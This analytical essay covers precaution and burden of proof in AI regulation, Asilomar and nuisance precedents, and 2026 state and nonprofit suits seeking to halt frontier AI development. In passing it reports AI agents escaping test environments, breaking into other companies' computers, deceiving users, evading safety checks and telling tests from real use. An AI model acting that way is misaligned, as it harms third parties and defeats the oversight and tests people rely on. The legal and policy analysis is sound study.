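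Under such a system, unclear evidence counts against the developer. False alarms are also hard to see, since few people notice when a patient dies because a good drug was still awaiting approval.

A defender of the "imagined fears" argument can reply that governments usually reverse the burden of proof only after people have died. Congress required companies to show that drugs were safe in 1938, after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent had killed about a hundred people. It added proof of effectiveness in 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly in other countries. Mark and Scher make the same point about aviation, where the government created the Federal Aviation Administration after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. But they conclude that a reactive response to AI may come too late.

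Civilian nuclear power is a partial exception. Congress provided for the licensing of private reactors in 1954, before the country had a commercial nuclear power station, though everyone had seen what an atomic bomb could do. Past deaths explain the drug laws, but the FDA presumes each new drug is dangerous before it has killed anyone, because it belongs to a class that has caused harm before. Whether frontier AI belongs in such a class is the same reference-class question that divides people over comics and chemicals.

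Licensing also works only if developers can realistically prove what the law requires. A drug trial compares the number of heart attacks or deaths among patients who took the drug and patients who did not. But scientists have no accepted test to show that people will keep control of a much more capable AI system. If the law required proof that no existing method can provide, the license would amount to a ban, and its supporters would have to defend it as one.

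### The European rule

European Union (EU) law has an explicit precautionary principle. Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU mentions it only in relation to the environment, but EU institutions also apply it to food and to human, animal and plant health. In 2000 the European Commission, the EU's executive, gave guidelines for using it in its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle*. The Commission wanted to permit early action while preventing governments from using vague health fears to keep out foreign goods.

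Before applying the precautionary principle, officials must identify a possible harmful effect and then have scientists evaluate it as fully as they can. The principle applies if the evaluation gives reasonable grounds for concern but cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. Officials then cannot use a lack of proof of cause and effect as an excuse for doing nothing. They should consider even a minority scientific view, provided that the scientists who hold it are credible and reputable.

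The European Commission says precautionary measures must be proportionate, treat similar cases alike, and fit with earlier measures in similar areas. Officials must compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting, though they may give health more weight than money. They must also review the measures as knowledge improves. A total ban is sometimes disproportionate and sometimes the only possible response. The Commission also counts funding research and warning the public as precautionary measures, and it accepts that the right decision may be to do nothing.

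The burden of proof varies, according to *The precautionary principle*, an official EUR-Lex summary. Consumers usually have to show that a product on the market is dangerous, but makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives need approval before selling them. For other products, officials may ask the producer to prove safety as a precaution in a particular case, but they cannot make this a general rule.

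The courts tested these ideas in a dispute over animal feed. Farmers gave pigs and poultry small doses of antibiotics to make them grow faster. Some scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria in people, making related human medicines useless. In 1998 the Council of the EU banned four of these antibiotics as feed additives. Pfizer Animal Health, the world's only producer of one of the four, virginiamycin, sued.

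Pfizer had a good argument, because the EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition had sided with the company. Segnana (2002) explains in *The Precautionary Principle* that Denmark had already banned virginiamycin, and that the Commission asked the committee whether the Danish data justified the ban. The committee answered that the additive posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and that a full assessment would need figures on how much resistance passed from animals to people. Danish doctors were not yet using the related human antibiotics. A further Danish study on live rats offered evidence of transfer, but the committee said it added nothing new.

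The EU's Court of First Instance nevertheless upheld the ban in September 2002. It held that the institutions did not need conclusive evidence that the risk was real or of how serious it would be, because the precautionary principle would have no purpose if they had to wait for harm to occur. But they could not act on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture" that nobody had scientifically verified. According to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), risk implies some probability of harm, and officials may not insist on zero risk.

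The court gave two reasons for letting politicians depart from the committee's advice. First, scientists can describe a risk, but they have no democratic mandate to decide how much of it society should accept. Second, resistance to antibiotics is practically irreversible, so it made sense to protect medicines that doctors might need later. Politicians who reject expert advice must still explain why, and their reasons must be at least as scientific as the advice. Segnana approves of this arrangement because it lets judges detect abuse without deciding which scientists are right.

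The distinction between a risk that is not fully proved and one that is purely hypothetical closely matches the distinction between plausible and speculative harm. Under the *Pfizer* test, a government could cite AI agents that have escaped from test environments, as the Council cited studies of resistance. A permanent loss of control is a harder case because the evidence does not cover the last step. *Pfizer* gives some support to those who want to act, since nobody had yet shown how far resistance would spread or how many patients would suffer. But researchers did have evidence for the crucial step, that resistance could pass from animals to people.

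### Can precaution forbid everything?

People who argue about the precautionary principle often mean different versions of it. The standard example of the weak version is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration. It says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Officials who follow it can still decide that a measure costs too much.

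Strong versions of the precautionary principle require regulators to act before harm is proved. The World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982, says that an activity should not proceed when its potential harm to nature is not fully understood. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists drew up in 1998, calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens harm, and places the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry it out. A call to halt all more capable AI systems until their developers prove them safe is also a strong version of the principle.

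In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) accepts the weak version as sensible but objects that the strong version forbids every option, including doing nothing. A ban on genetically modified crops avoids one set of possible harms, but people who could have eaten those crops may go hungry. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. If every possible serious harm is a reason to stop, the principle requires governments both to ban the technology and not to ban it.

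Sunstein thinks the strong principle seems to give clear advice only when people overlook some of the risks, and that this is why they miss the contradiction. They pay most attention to dangers that come easily to mind, feel losses more strongly than missed gains, and tend to trust nature more than human inventions.

The objection applies fairly strongly to AI. A halt might delay new medicines, and a rival country might keep developing AI and gain military power. Supporters of a halt cannot dismiss these harms as uncertain, because the harm they want to prevent is uncertain too.

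In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Noah Sachs (2011) argues that Sunstein criticizes an exaggerated version of the principle. As Sachs understands it, the principle is a rule for where the government should place the burden of proof when a private activity threatens serious harm. Drug and pesticide laws already work this way without causing paralysis. This answers the charge of contradiction, but a regulator who applied the rule without considering the harm done by delay could still make bad decisions.

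The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), adds a test of consistency. A version of the principle should state how serious a harm must be, and how good the evidence for it must be, to justify a precaution. The precaution itself must not create a harm that meets the same conditions. Suppose the rule is that a scientifically plausible threat of mass death justifies stopping an activity. A well-supported case that the halt would lead to a war between great powers would block it, but a vague loss of future inventions would not, because that loss is neither specific nor catastrophic enough.

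Steel's test rightly shifts the argument about AI to evidence on both sides. Opponents would have to show how a halt would cause a comparable disaster, with evidence as good as they demand from their critics. The test does not provide a rule for choosing when both disasters are plausible, such as comparing expected losses or avoiding the worst possible outcome.

### Asilomar

The best-known case of scientists taking precautions against an unproved catastrophe began in the early 1970s, when the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into bacteria. Researchers had learned to combine genes from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. The virus, SV40, causes tumors in rodents. Other scientists were alarmed because the bacterium, *E. coli*, lives in the human gut, and Berg postponed the experiment.

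In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. Nobody had been hurt, and the group acknowledged that their concern rested on judgments of potential risk, not on demonstrated harm. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

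The following February, some 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California. After several days of argument, they agreed that most of the work should resume under safeguards that matched the estimated danger:

- Researchers could do the safest experiments under ordinary good laboratory practice.
- Riskier experiments needed stronger physical barriers, such as safety cabinets and sealed rooms with controlled air flow.
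- For many experiments, scientists would also use weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory.
- They would put off a few experiments altogether, including work with genes from highly dangerous pathogens.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in 1976. Because it funded much of the research, it could enforce them by withholding money. Congress debated several bills to regulate the field but passed none. NIH researchers also tested the fears directly by putting DNA from a mouse tumor virus into *E. coli* in a high-containment laboratory and giving the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its rules from 1978 onward, and by the early 1980s most experiments no longer needed special approval.

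Advocates of AI limits like this history because scientists stopped promising work over a harm that had never happened, and their field flourished anyway. By 1982, the FDA had approved human insulin made by altered bacteria. Opponents of limits can reply that the feared epidemic never came. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later regretted it and thought the danger had been greatly exaggerated. Opponents can also say that scientists managed the risk largely by themselves, without a statute or court order.

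Each side's account of the pause is incomplete. The pause covered two narrow types of experiment and lasted about seven months, so it is a poor precedent for an open-ended freeze on all more capable AI. It also wasn't pure self-government, since the NIH controlled the funding. Conditions were unusually favorable because the researchers who agreed to stop were a fairly small, mostly academic community, and few companies had a stake in the result. Today's AI companies have far more money at stake as they compete for customers and investors.

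Asilomar is a better precedent for graded restrictions. Without having to agree on whether the danger was real, the participants allowed work to continue where an accident would probably be minor, kept it behind barriers where an accident might be worse, and loosened the rules when experiments came out well. This approach depends on being able to study the danger safely on a small scale. The NIH researchers could learn something about the worst case from mice in a sealed room. A test of one AI system is much less certain to show how a far more capable one would behave.

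### How much evidence AI policy should require

Almost everyone in the AI debate claims to want policy based on evidence. The National Law Review article that opposes early regulation calls for an approach that is "agile, evidence-based, and iterative". It warns that rules written for today's models could lock in current designs and hinder safer ones. It also argues that lawmakers should see how far existing law on product liability, privacy and contracts can handle AI before writing new laws. On this view, evidence is mainly something governments should wait for.

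Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2025) use the phrase differently in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, an article in *Science*. They argue that scientific understanding should guide policy, and that policy should help produce evidence faster. They suggest that governments encourage companies to evaluate models before release, require more disclosure about safety practices, protect outside researchers who look for flaws, and monitor harm after release. In an earlier proposal, Bommasani and several of the same colleagues recommended that policymakers work out in advance which evidence would trigger which response. This would make it harder for either side to change its standard of proof after seeing the results.

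In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell agree that evidence is indispensable but think that requiring a high standard of evidence before regulating leads to systematic neglect of some risks. Harms that are easy to measure or resemble earlier ones get more attention than diffuse or new ones. Companies also control much of the information about their own systems and can choose what to publish.

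Some critics of the "imagined fears" argument compare the present debate to earlier ones over tobacco and fossil fuels, in which companies called for more research to postpone regulation. The comparison gives reason to be wary of motives but does not prove that people who ask for evidence on AI are acting in bad faith. Tobacco companies were also disputing a large body of evidence that smoking was killing people. The evidence on AI catastrophe is much thinner, so it is more reasonable to ask for more.

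Casper and his co-authors conclude that regulation should first aim to find and study risks. They list 15 policies that would help, including registering advanced models, reporting incidents, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a similar approach, and both groups would probably support a rule requiring developers to report a model's escape from a test environment. They differ more in emphasis, since Casper and his co-authors worry more that demands for proof will block useful rules, while Bommasani and colleagues also worry that hype will produce bad ones.

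The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs and more than a hundred experts help write, says governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI capabilities change quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt ineffective or even harmful rules, while those that wait for better evidence may leave people exposed. The report does not recommend a particular policy. It also says that models have become better at telling a test from real use, which makes reassuring test results harder to trust.

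Waiting helps only if somebody is collecting the missing information. Public researchers could measure lead in children's blood without asking Ethyl Corporation for permission, but outsiders cannot examine an unreleased AI model unless its developer lets them. If lawmakers demanded proof of serious harm before requiring companies to share test results and report accidents, much of the evidence would stay with the companies that have the most to lose from it.

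## Lawsuits that ask a court to halt AI development

No American agency licenses frontier AI models, so people who want to stop the next generation from being developed have gone to court. Courts can act before a disaster, since the main purpose of an injunction is to prevent harm that money could not repair afterward. But the plaintiff has to prove its case, and judges usually want evidence that the harm is likely as well as severe. Federal courts have the strictest requirements, and the states and nonprofits that asked for limits on AI development in 2026 all filed in state courts.

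### Who may sue over a future harm

A federal court first asks whether the plaintiff has standing, which requires an injury of its own that is actual or imminent. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court interpreted "imminent" strictly, holding by five votes to four that a future injury must be "certainly impending". Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups had challenged a surveillance law because they feared that the government would intercept their conversations with people abroad. Their fear depended on five guesses: that officials would target their contacts, that they would use this law to do it, that a special court would approve, that the interception would succeed, and that it would include the plaintiffs' own conversations.

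In a footnote, the Court admitted that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm. A year later, in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*, it presented "certainly impending" harm and a "substantial risk" of harm as alternatives, but didn't say how large a risk must be to count as substantial. The choice between them matters for AI because hardly anyone could prove that a permanent loss of control is certainly impending, but a judge might accept that the risk is substantial.

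A judge who followed *Clapper* closely would consider how many uncertain steps lie between the next model and the catastrophe. Plaintiffs could answer that the chain in *Clapper* began with a decision that officials might never make, while AI companies openly intend to build more capable systems. That removes doubt about the first step but not about later ones, such as a system escaping in a way that nobody can reverse. The Court has allowed suits over widely shared injuries if they are concrete, so it would not matter that a catastrophe would hurt everyone.

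Advocacy groups also have trouble establishing standing by pointing to money they have spent. The plaintiffs in *Clapper* had spent money to protect their conversations, and the Court said they could not create standing by paying to avoid a speculative harm. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Court unanimously rejected a similar claim by groups that opposed an abortion drug and had spent money campaigning against it. In federal court, the four nonprofits' claim about diverted resources would probably fail too.

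### Likely harm, hardship and the public interest

A plaintiff with standing may wait years for a trial. To stop an activity in the meantime, it needs a preliminary injunction. *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) requires a plaintiff in federal court to show four things:

- It is likely to win the case.
- It is likely to suffer irreparable harm before the case ends.
- The balance of hardships favors it.
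- An injunction would serve the public interest.

Environmental groups sued to limit the US Navy's sonar training off Southern California because sonar can injure whales and dolphins. The lower courts thought a "possibility" of irreparable harm could be enough to limit the training. The Supreme Court called this standard too lenient but decided the case on a different ground. It held that the Navy's need for realistic training against quiet submarines outweighed even likely harm to the whales, and it relied heavily on statements from senior officers. A judge would probably give similar weight to federal officials who said that a freeze on AI development would help China.

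The requirement of likely harm *before the case ends* is especially hard to meet for AI catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent over the next 20 years, with the same risk each year, the chance during a two-year lawsuit is just under 3 percent. Plaintiffs could reply that the irreversible step may come long before the harm. For example, if a dangerous model copied itself onto outside computers during the case, a later judgment might be useless.

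Judge Richard Posner expressed the balance of hardships as a formula in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). A court should grant the preliminary injunction if

P × H(plaintiff) > (1 − P) × H(defendant)

P is the chance that the plaintiff will win at trial. The two H terms are the irreparable harm the plaintiff would suffer if the court wrongly refused the order and the irreparable harm the defendant would suffer if the court wrongly granted it. A plaintiff with a 20 percent chance of winning should get the order if its harm would be 100 and the defendant's would be 20, because 20 percent of 100 (20) is more than 80 percent of 20 (16).

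The formula fails if one side claims an unlimited loss. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, any chance of winning above zero justifies an injunction, and anyone could stop any project by calling it apocalyptic. Judges therefore need a minimum standard of evidence before they decide a case on the size of a possible disaster. *Winter* sets one by requiring that the harm be likely, but this also excludes improbable disasters that are well worth preventing.

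### What California courts ask instead

Neither the Constitution's limits on who may sue in federal court nor *Winter* binds state courts. The nonprofits sued under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which lets a judge stop anyone who engages or "proposes to engage" in an unlawful or unfair business practice. Since 2004, a private plaintiff suing under the UCL must have lost money or property because of the practice.

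In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organization can meet this requirement by diverting resources. The association's staff had spent many hours helping doctors respond to an insurer's policy, and the court counted that time as a loss because the work served the association's existing mission and was separate from the lawsuit. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), one of the four nonprofits, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, says it shifted resources from other work to addressing AI risks. It will need to show that the companies' practices caused this shift, and that it spent the resources before the suit and separately from it.

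When deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction, California judges weigh the plaintiff's likelihood of winning together with how the harm to the plaintiff without the order compares with the harm to the defendant from it. A stronger showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other, but a plaintiff with no real chance of winning cannot get an injunction. This sliding scale makes it easier to get an injunction over a severe but unlikely harm than *Winter* does.

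The companies might prefer federal court, but if a federal judge agreed that the nonprofits had no standing, the judge would usually return the case to state court, where the federal standing rule does not apply. OpenAI has already failed to move Florida's suit to federal court. Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back because the company and its co-defendants had clearly not met the requirements for federal jurisdiction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*.

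### Nuisances that have not happened yet

The best precedents for stopping a feared harm come from pollution cases. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, such as health or safety. Courts sometimes stop an *anticipatory* nuisance, one that has not yet harmed anyone.

*Reserve Mining v. EPA*, the Lake Superior case that influenced the decision on leaded petrol, shows how a court can act on a danger without halting the activity that causes it. The company was dumping about 67,000 tons of waste rock into the lake every day. In April 1974, after a months-long trial, Judge Miles Lord ordered the plant to close at once, but an appeals court suspended his order within days.

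The full Eighth Circuit decided the case in 1975 without finding that the fibers in the water were more likely than not to make anyone ill. A study of tissue from dead Duluth residents who had drunk the water had found almost no fibers. Arnold Brown, a pathologist and neutral expert appointed by the court, could not predict as a scientist that people would get cancer, but as a doctor he did not want a known carcinogen in their water. The judges reasoned similarly and ordered the dumping to end. They let the plant keep running while the company arranged to dispose of the waste on land, because the danger was not imminent and more than 3,000 people worked there. The dumping stopped in 1980.

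The Eighth Circuit could act without proof that harm was probable because a federal pollution law covered discharges "endangering" health. The judges in *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981) relied instead on the common law of nuisance. A company had opened a state-permitted landfill for toxic chemicals in an Illinois village. The site lay partly above an abandoned coal mine, and the village's experts testified that the ground could sink and let the chemicals into the groundwater. After a trial of more than a hundred days, the trial judge ordered the company to close the landfill and dig up the waste.

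The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the order. It said a court may stop an activity when it is "highly probable" that a nuisance will result, but not when the danger is merely uncertain. Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the result but thought this standard too strict. He proposed that courts accept a lower probability when the possible harm is more severe, the same reasoning Judge Wright used in *Ethyl*. State geologists later found that chemicals were moving through the soil much faster than the site's planners had expected.

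The nonprofits would do well under Ryan's approach, but his colleagues did not adopt it, and Illinois law does not bind a California judge. The facts also differ. Everyone in Wilsonville knew what the chemicals would do to people who drank them, and the parties disagreed about whether the chemicals would get out. AI agents have already got out of their test environments, and the harder question is what a much more capable system would do if it got out.

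### Frost bacteria and black holes

Two other cases concerned new science, with no past accidents to learn from. In the early 1980s, scientists at the University of California, Berkeley wanted to spray potato plants with genetically altered bacteria to protect them from frost. The activist Jeremy Rifkin and his group, the Foundation on Economic Trends, sued the NIH, which had approved the experiment. One fear was that the bacteria would spread and affect rainfall, since the natural strain helps ice form.

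In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the D.C. Circuit kept the experiment on hold. Judge Wright, again writing for the court, found that the NIH had barely considered whether the bacteria might spread, although federal law requires agencies to assess the environmental effects of what they approve. He did not find that the bacteria were dangerous, and he lifted a broader order that had stopped the NIH from approving any similar experiment. Researchers carried out the first field trials in 1987, and the feared damage did not occur.

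The case is a good model for a court that cannot judge the science, because a judge can still tell whether an agency adequately studied the risks. It is less useful against AI companies, because the environmental law in *Heckler* applies to federal agencies, and no agency has to approve the training of a private model. Plaintiffs could use the case more easily if the government began to fund or license training runs.

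In March 2008, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. They feared that its collisions would create a black hole or some other object that could destroy the Earth. The judge dismissed *Sancho v. Department of Energy* that September, after the collider had started, without ruling on the physics. The United States had paid for less than a tenth of the project, too little to bring it under the National Environmental Policy Act. In 2010 an appeals court ruled that a speculative fear of future harm does not create standing, and that "the alleged injury, destruction of the earth" could not be attributed to the American government because it did not control the collider.

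The legal scholar Eric Johnson examined the dispute in *The Black Hole Case* (2009). He thought a judge in such a case has two bad options: to decide a question of theoretical physics that the judge cannot understand, or to defer to the experts, nearly all of whom work in the field and want the experiment to go ahead. Cost-benefit analysis also works badly when one possible outcome is the end of the world.

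Johnson suggested that judges examine how reliable the safety assurances are, which they can do without redoing the science. They can ask whether the underlying theory is stable, whether the work contains mistakes, whether the people responsible have been credulous or careless, and whether money, careers or loyalty may have biased them. Physicists always concluded that the collider was safe, but their reasons changed over the years. At first they thought such machines could not make black holes at all. When newer theories suggested that the machines might, a 2003 report relied on the prediction that tiny black holes evaporate at once. A 2008 report added that cosmic rays have long caused similar collisions without destroying dense stars.

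AI companies would do worse on these questions than the physicists did. Nobody has a settled theory of why large models behave as they do, and OpenAI learned from Hugging Face that its own agents were attacking another company. The companies also employ many of the leading experts and have enormous sums at stake. Above all, they have nothing like the physicists' evidence that stars had survived natural versions of the experiment.

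But Johnson's questions only help a judge decide how much to trust an assurance. A poor safety case does not show that disaster is likely, and the plaintiffs' experts should have to answer the same questions about their theory, mistakes and biases.

### Nine states against OpenAI

The 2026 suits ask for different limits on development. In mid-November, no court had ordered any of them.

| Plaintiff | Date | Where | Limit on development |
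|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 1 June; motion on 28 September | Highlands County, Florida | No new OpenAI models without independent safeguards and approval |
| Eight other states | 14 October | Their own state courts | No self-improving OpenAI models unless aligned with human values |
| Four nonprofits | 12 November | San Francisco | No systems more capable than the current best, at five developers |

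Florida sued five OpenAI entities and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the complaint has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, and seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The state had been reviewing the ChatGPT logs of the man accused of shooting two people dead at Florida State University in 2025. OpenAI denies responsibility for the shooting and calls ChatGPT a general-purpose tool that people use for legitimate purposes.

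The September motion extended a case about misled consumers and endangered children to future models. Florida argues that it does not have to prove irreparable harm, as the usual test for an injunction requires. According to Tom's Hardware, the state says its consumer protection law requires only a "clear legal right" to relief, which it can show by proving that it will probably win. But the remedy still has to fit the wrong. If OpenAI lied to parents about ChatGPT, a judge can order it to stop lying, and perhaps to stop serving children. It is much harder to justify a ban on unapproved models on that basis, so that part of the motion depends largely on the recent break-ins by OpenAI's agents.

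Three days before Florida's motion, OpenAI announced that it was pausing the training of its most capable models. It says it will resume only when it has additional safeguards, and that it wants rules for the whole industry. The pause helps OpenAI's case because harm from a new model is less likely while training is paused, which makes an order less urgent. It also helps Florida's case, because an order would burden OpenAI less during the pause, and without one the company can resume training whenever it likes. Florida's motion was still pending in November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

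The eight states that sued in October are Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They accuse OpenAI of misleading users about safety and creating a public nuisance, mainly because ChatGPT allegedly reinforced delusions and coached people to harm themselves or others. RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026) reports that Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, also told the court about AI agents hacking into companies and deceiving users. OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and pointed to its parental controls and protections for younger users, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026).

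The states' demand about self-improving models would be hard to enforce. An injunction must be clear about what the defendant may not do, because a company that disobeys can be held in contempt of court. The phrase "aligned with human values" leaves open whose values count and what test a model must pass. Florida's version is more workable because an outside reviewer would make the technical decision, though a judge would still have to decide who is qualified and what the reviewer should look for.

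### The nonprofits' complaint

The November complaint runs to 63 pages. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed it for the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the groups call unlawful:

- having AI systems help to build their own, better successors (recursive self-improvement);
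- trying to create artificial general intelligence, which would be broadly as smart as people, or superintelligence, which would surpass them;
- releasing advanced models that could bring about a catastrophe;
- releasing models that break into other people's computers;
- releasing models that their developers might be unable to contain.

The UCL mostly borrows its prohibitions from other laws. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the nonprofits accuse the companies of violating California policies that promote the safe development of frontier AI, forbid businesses to create a public nuisance, and protect computers from unauthorized access. The nonprofits also cite a California law that bars developers from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That law settles who is responsible if an agent does damage, but does not help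 show that future damage is likely.

The claim about hacking is the strongest because the events have already happened and the law already forbids people from doing the same things. The companies can still argue that a law against intrusion requires intent, and that they tried to keep their agents confined. The claim about general intelligence is the weakest because no California law prohibits building it, and a policy of promoting safe development implies that development will continue.

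In their nuisance claim, the nonprofits argue that the companies are already endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, citing both past incidents and possible future harm. A judge might accept this argument for agents that break into computers, and order the companies to contain them better. To extend the order to all more capable models, the judge would have to find that each one is highly likely to cause serious harm, or adopt something like Ryan's sliding scale.

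Besides the freeze on more capable systems, the nonprofits want the judge to bar the companies from letting AI conduct or direct research on such systems by itself. This second ban is easier to define because an inspector can check whether a person or an AI is running an experiment, whereas the freeze requires a measure of capability. A new model might be better at chemistry and worse at hacking, and the requested order, as EconoTimes describes it, does not specify whether that counts as more capable. The freeze would probably also limit each company to the capability of its own best system, so Meta could not build a model that merely matched one OpenAI already sells.

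No defendant had filed a response by 13 November. Meta declined to comment, and the others did not immediately answer reporters' questions.

### Quoting the executives

The plaintiffs in the AI suits quote the defendants' own leaders, whereas the collider's opponents had to argue against the people who built it. Florida told the court that this was "a rare request for an injunction where the Defendants themselves have publicly endorsed it", according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*. Altman and others had called for slower development, and Florida wrote that they had asked the government "to tie them to the mast".

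Courts normally exclude secondhand statements as hearsay, but a party's own words are usually admissible against it. A chief executive's statements can count as the company's own, but under California's rules an ordinary employee's often do not. A judge might therefore refuse to admit the resignation message of Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher whom Florida quotes. Coxon could still testify in person, where the companies' lawyers could question him.

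The statements' value to a plaintiff depends on what the plaintiff has to prove. They are good evidence that the companies knew of a danger, which matters for negligence and for the claim that OpenAI told customers its product was safe. They also make it hard for a company to dismiss the danger as science fiction in court. But an executive's prediction may rest on solid evidence inside the company or on a guess, and the judge has to find out which.

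The quotations vary widely in quality. The nonprofits cite Altman's remark in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". He added that there would be great companies in the meantime, and the remark sounds at least partly like a joke. It also isn't about any model the company now wants to train.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that he saw a 25 percent chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". The figure is a personal estimate, and the phrase could cover many outcomes besides extinction. Amodei was also talking about AI as a whole, including systems built by others. Someone could accept his estimate and still think that stopping five American developers would increase the danger.

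According to Athrappully, the nonprofits cite a warning in Anthropic's stock market filing of 10 November that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. Companies list possible disasters in these filings partly so that investors cannot later claim they were not warned. The filing is evidence that Anthropic considers the risk worth disclosing, but it does not show how likely the harm is. It is also evidence that victims might never be compensated, which supports an injunction because courts prefer to award damages when money can repair the harm.

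The most useful statement comes from Paul Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board. According to Tom's Hardware, he saw "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and said that OpenAI was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. His statement is about a particular company, a short period and whether the company's safeguards are adequate, which are the matters a judge must decide. However, he gave no probability, and he was not necessarily speaking for the whole board.

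Altman also told the UN Security Council in September that OpenAI "should not train models" without an extremely strong case that people can keep them under control. A judge could reasonably ask him to produce that case. But a company's own standard doesn't automatically become its legal duty, and supporting industry-wide rules doesn't mean consenting to a court order against one firm.

Using such statements in court may also discourage people from making them. If a candid warning can lead a court to shut down a company, the company's lawyers will advise executives to say less, and the public will learn less about the danger. Securities law limits this effect by requiring public companies to disclose important risks to investors, but it does not require anyone to discuss catastrophic risks in interviews.

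### Objections to a halt by injunction

Pascal Hetzscholdt, who writes a newsletter on AI and law, finds the evidence of control problems increasingly persuasive but calls the claims of existential risk speculative. In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) objects that the complaint equates incomplete understanding of a system with an inability to control it. People cannot fully predict aircraft or medicines either, and governments permit both because they can test and monitor them. The nonprofits can reply that aircraft do not look for ways around their safety checks. That reply is fair for AI agents that have looked for ways around theirs, but it more directly supports a duty to contain those agents than a ban on all more capable systems.

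A halt would also give a single judge power over a question that elected politicians are debating. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court warned that judges may not use the UCL to impose their own ideas of fairness or to prohibit conduct that the legislature has permitted. California judges can also decline UCL cases that would require them to act as regulators. The companies could point out that California's frontier AI law relies mainly on disclosure and does not forbid more capable models. President Trump wants a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*.

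Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, says his group is only asking the court to apply existing law. He has a point, since the legislature deliberately wrote the UCL in broad terms, and under *Cel-Tech* a practice is not lawful just because nobody has banned it. An executive order alone also cannot cancel a state law. Kobach says the states are "not going to hold our breath" for federal legislation. But the Irreplaceable Education Fund also wants the new Congress to freeze AI development, so the nonprofits do not treat a court order as a substitute for legislation. A temporary order that kept matters as they were until Congress acted would intrude less on Congress's role than a permanent one.

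Judges also lack the staff to supervise an AI company. They can appoint neutral experts, as in the Lake Superior case, and outside monitors who report to the court, but even the nonprofits' allies admit that this may not be enough. Phil Aroneanu, who runs the Irreplaceable Education Fund, says a pause must define the forbidden work, the method of checking and the penalty, and must include government inspections, according to UA.News' *US lawsuit seeks to halt development of new AI models*. A failed request for an injunction could still produce evidence, because plaintiffs whose case isn't dismissed early can usually demand internal documents and question executives under oath.

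OpenAI has raised free speech in separate suits over the Florida State University shooting. A victim's widow told the court that the First Amendment cannot shield the company (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). OpenAI also argued that it is not liable when criminals use factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). These defenses fit claims about what a chatbot told someone, which make up most of the eight states' case. They are weaker against a limit on training, though an order against releasing a finished model could be challenged as a prior restraint.

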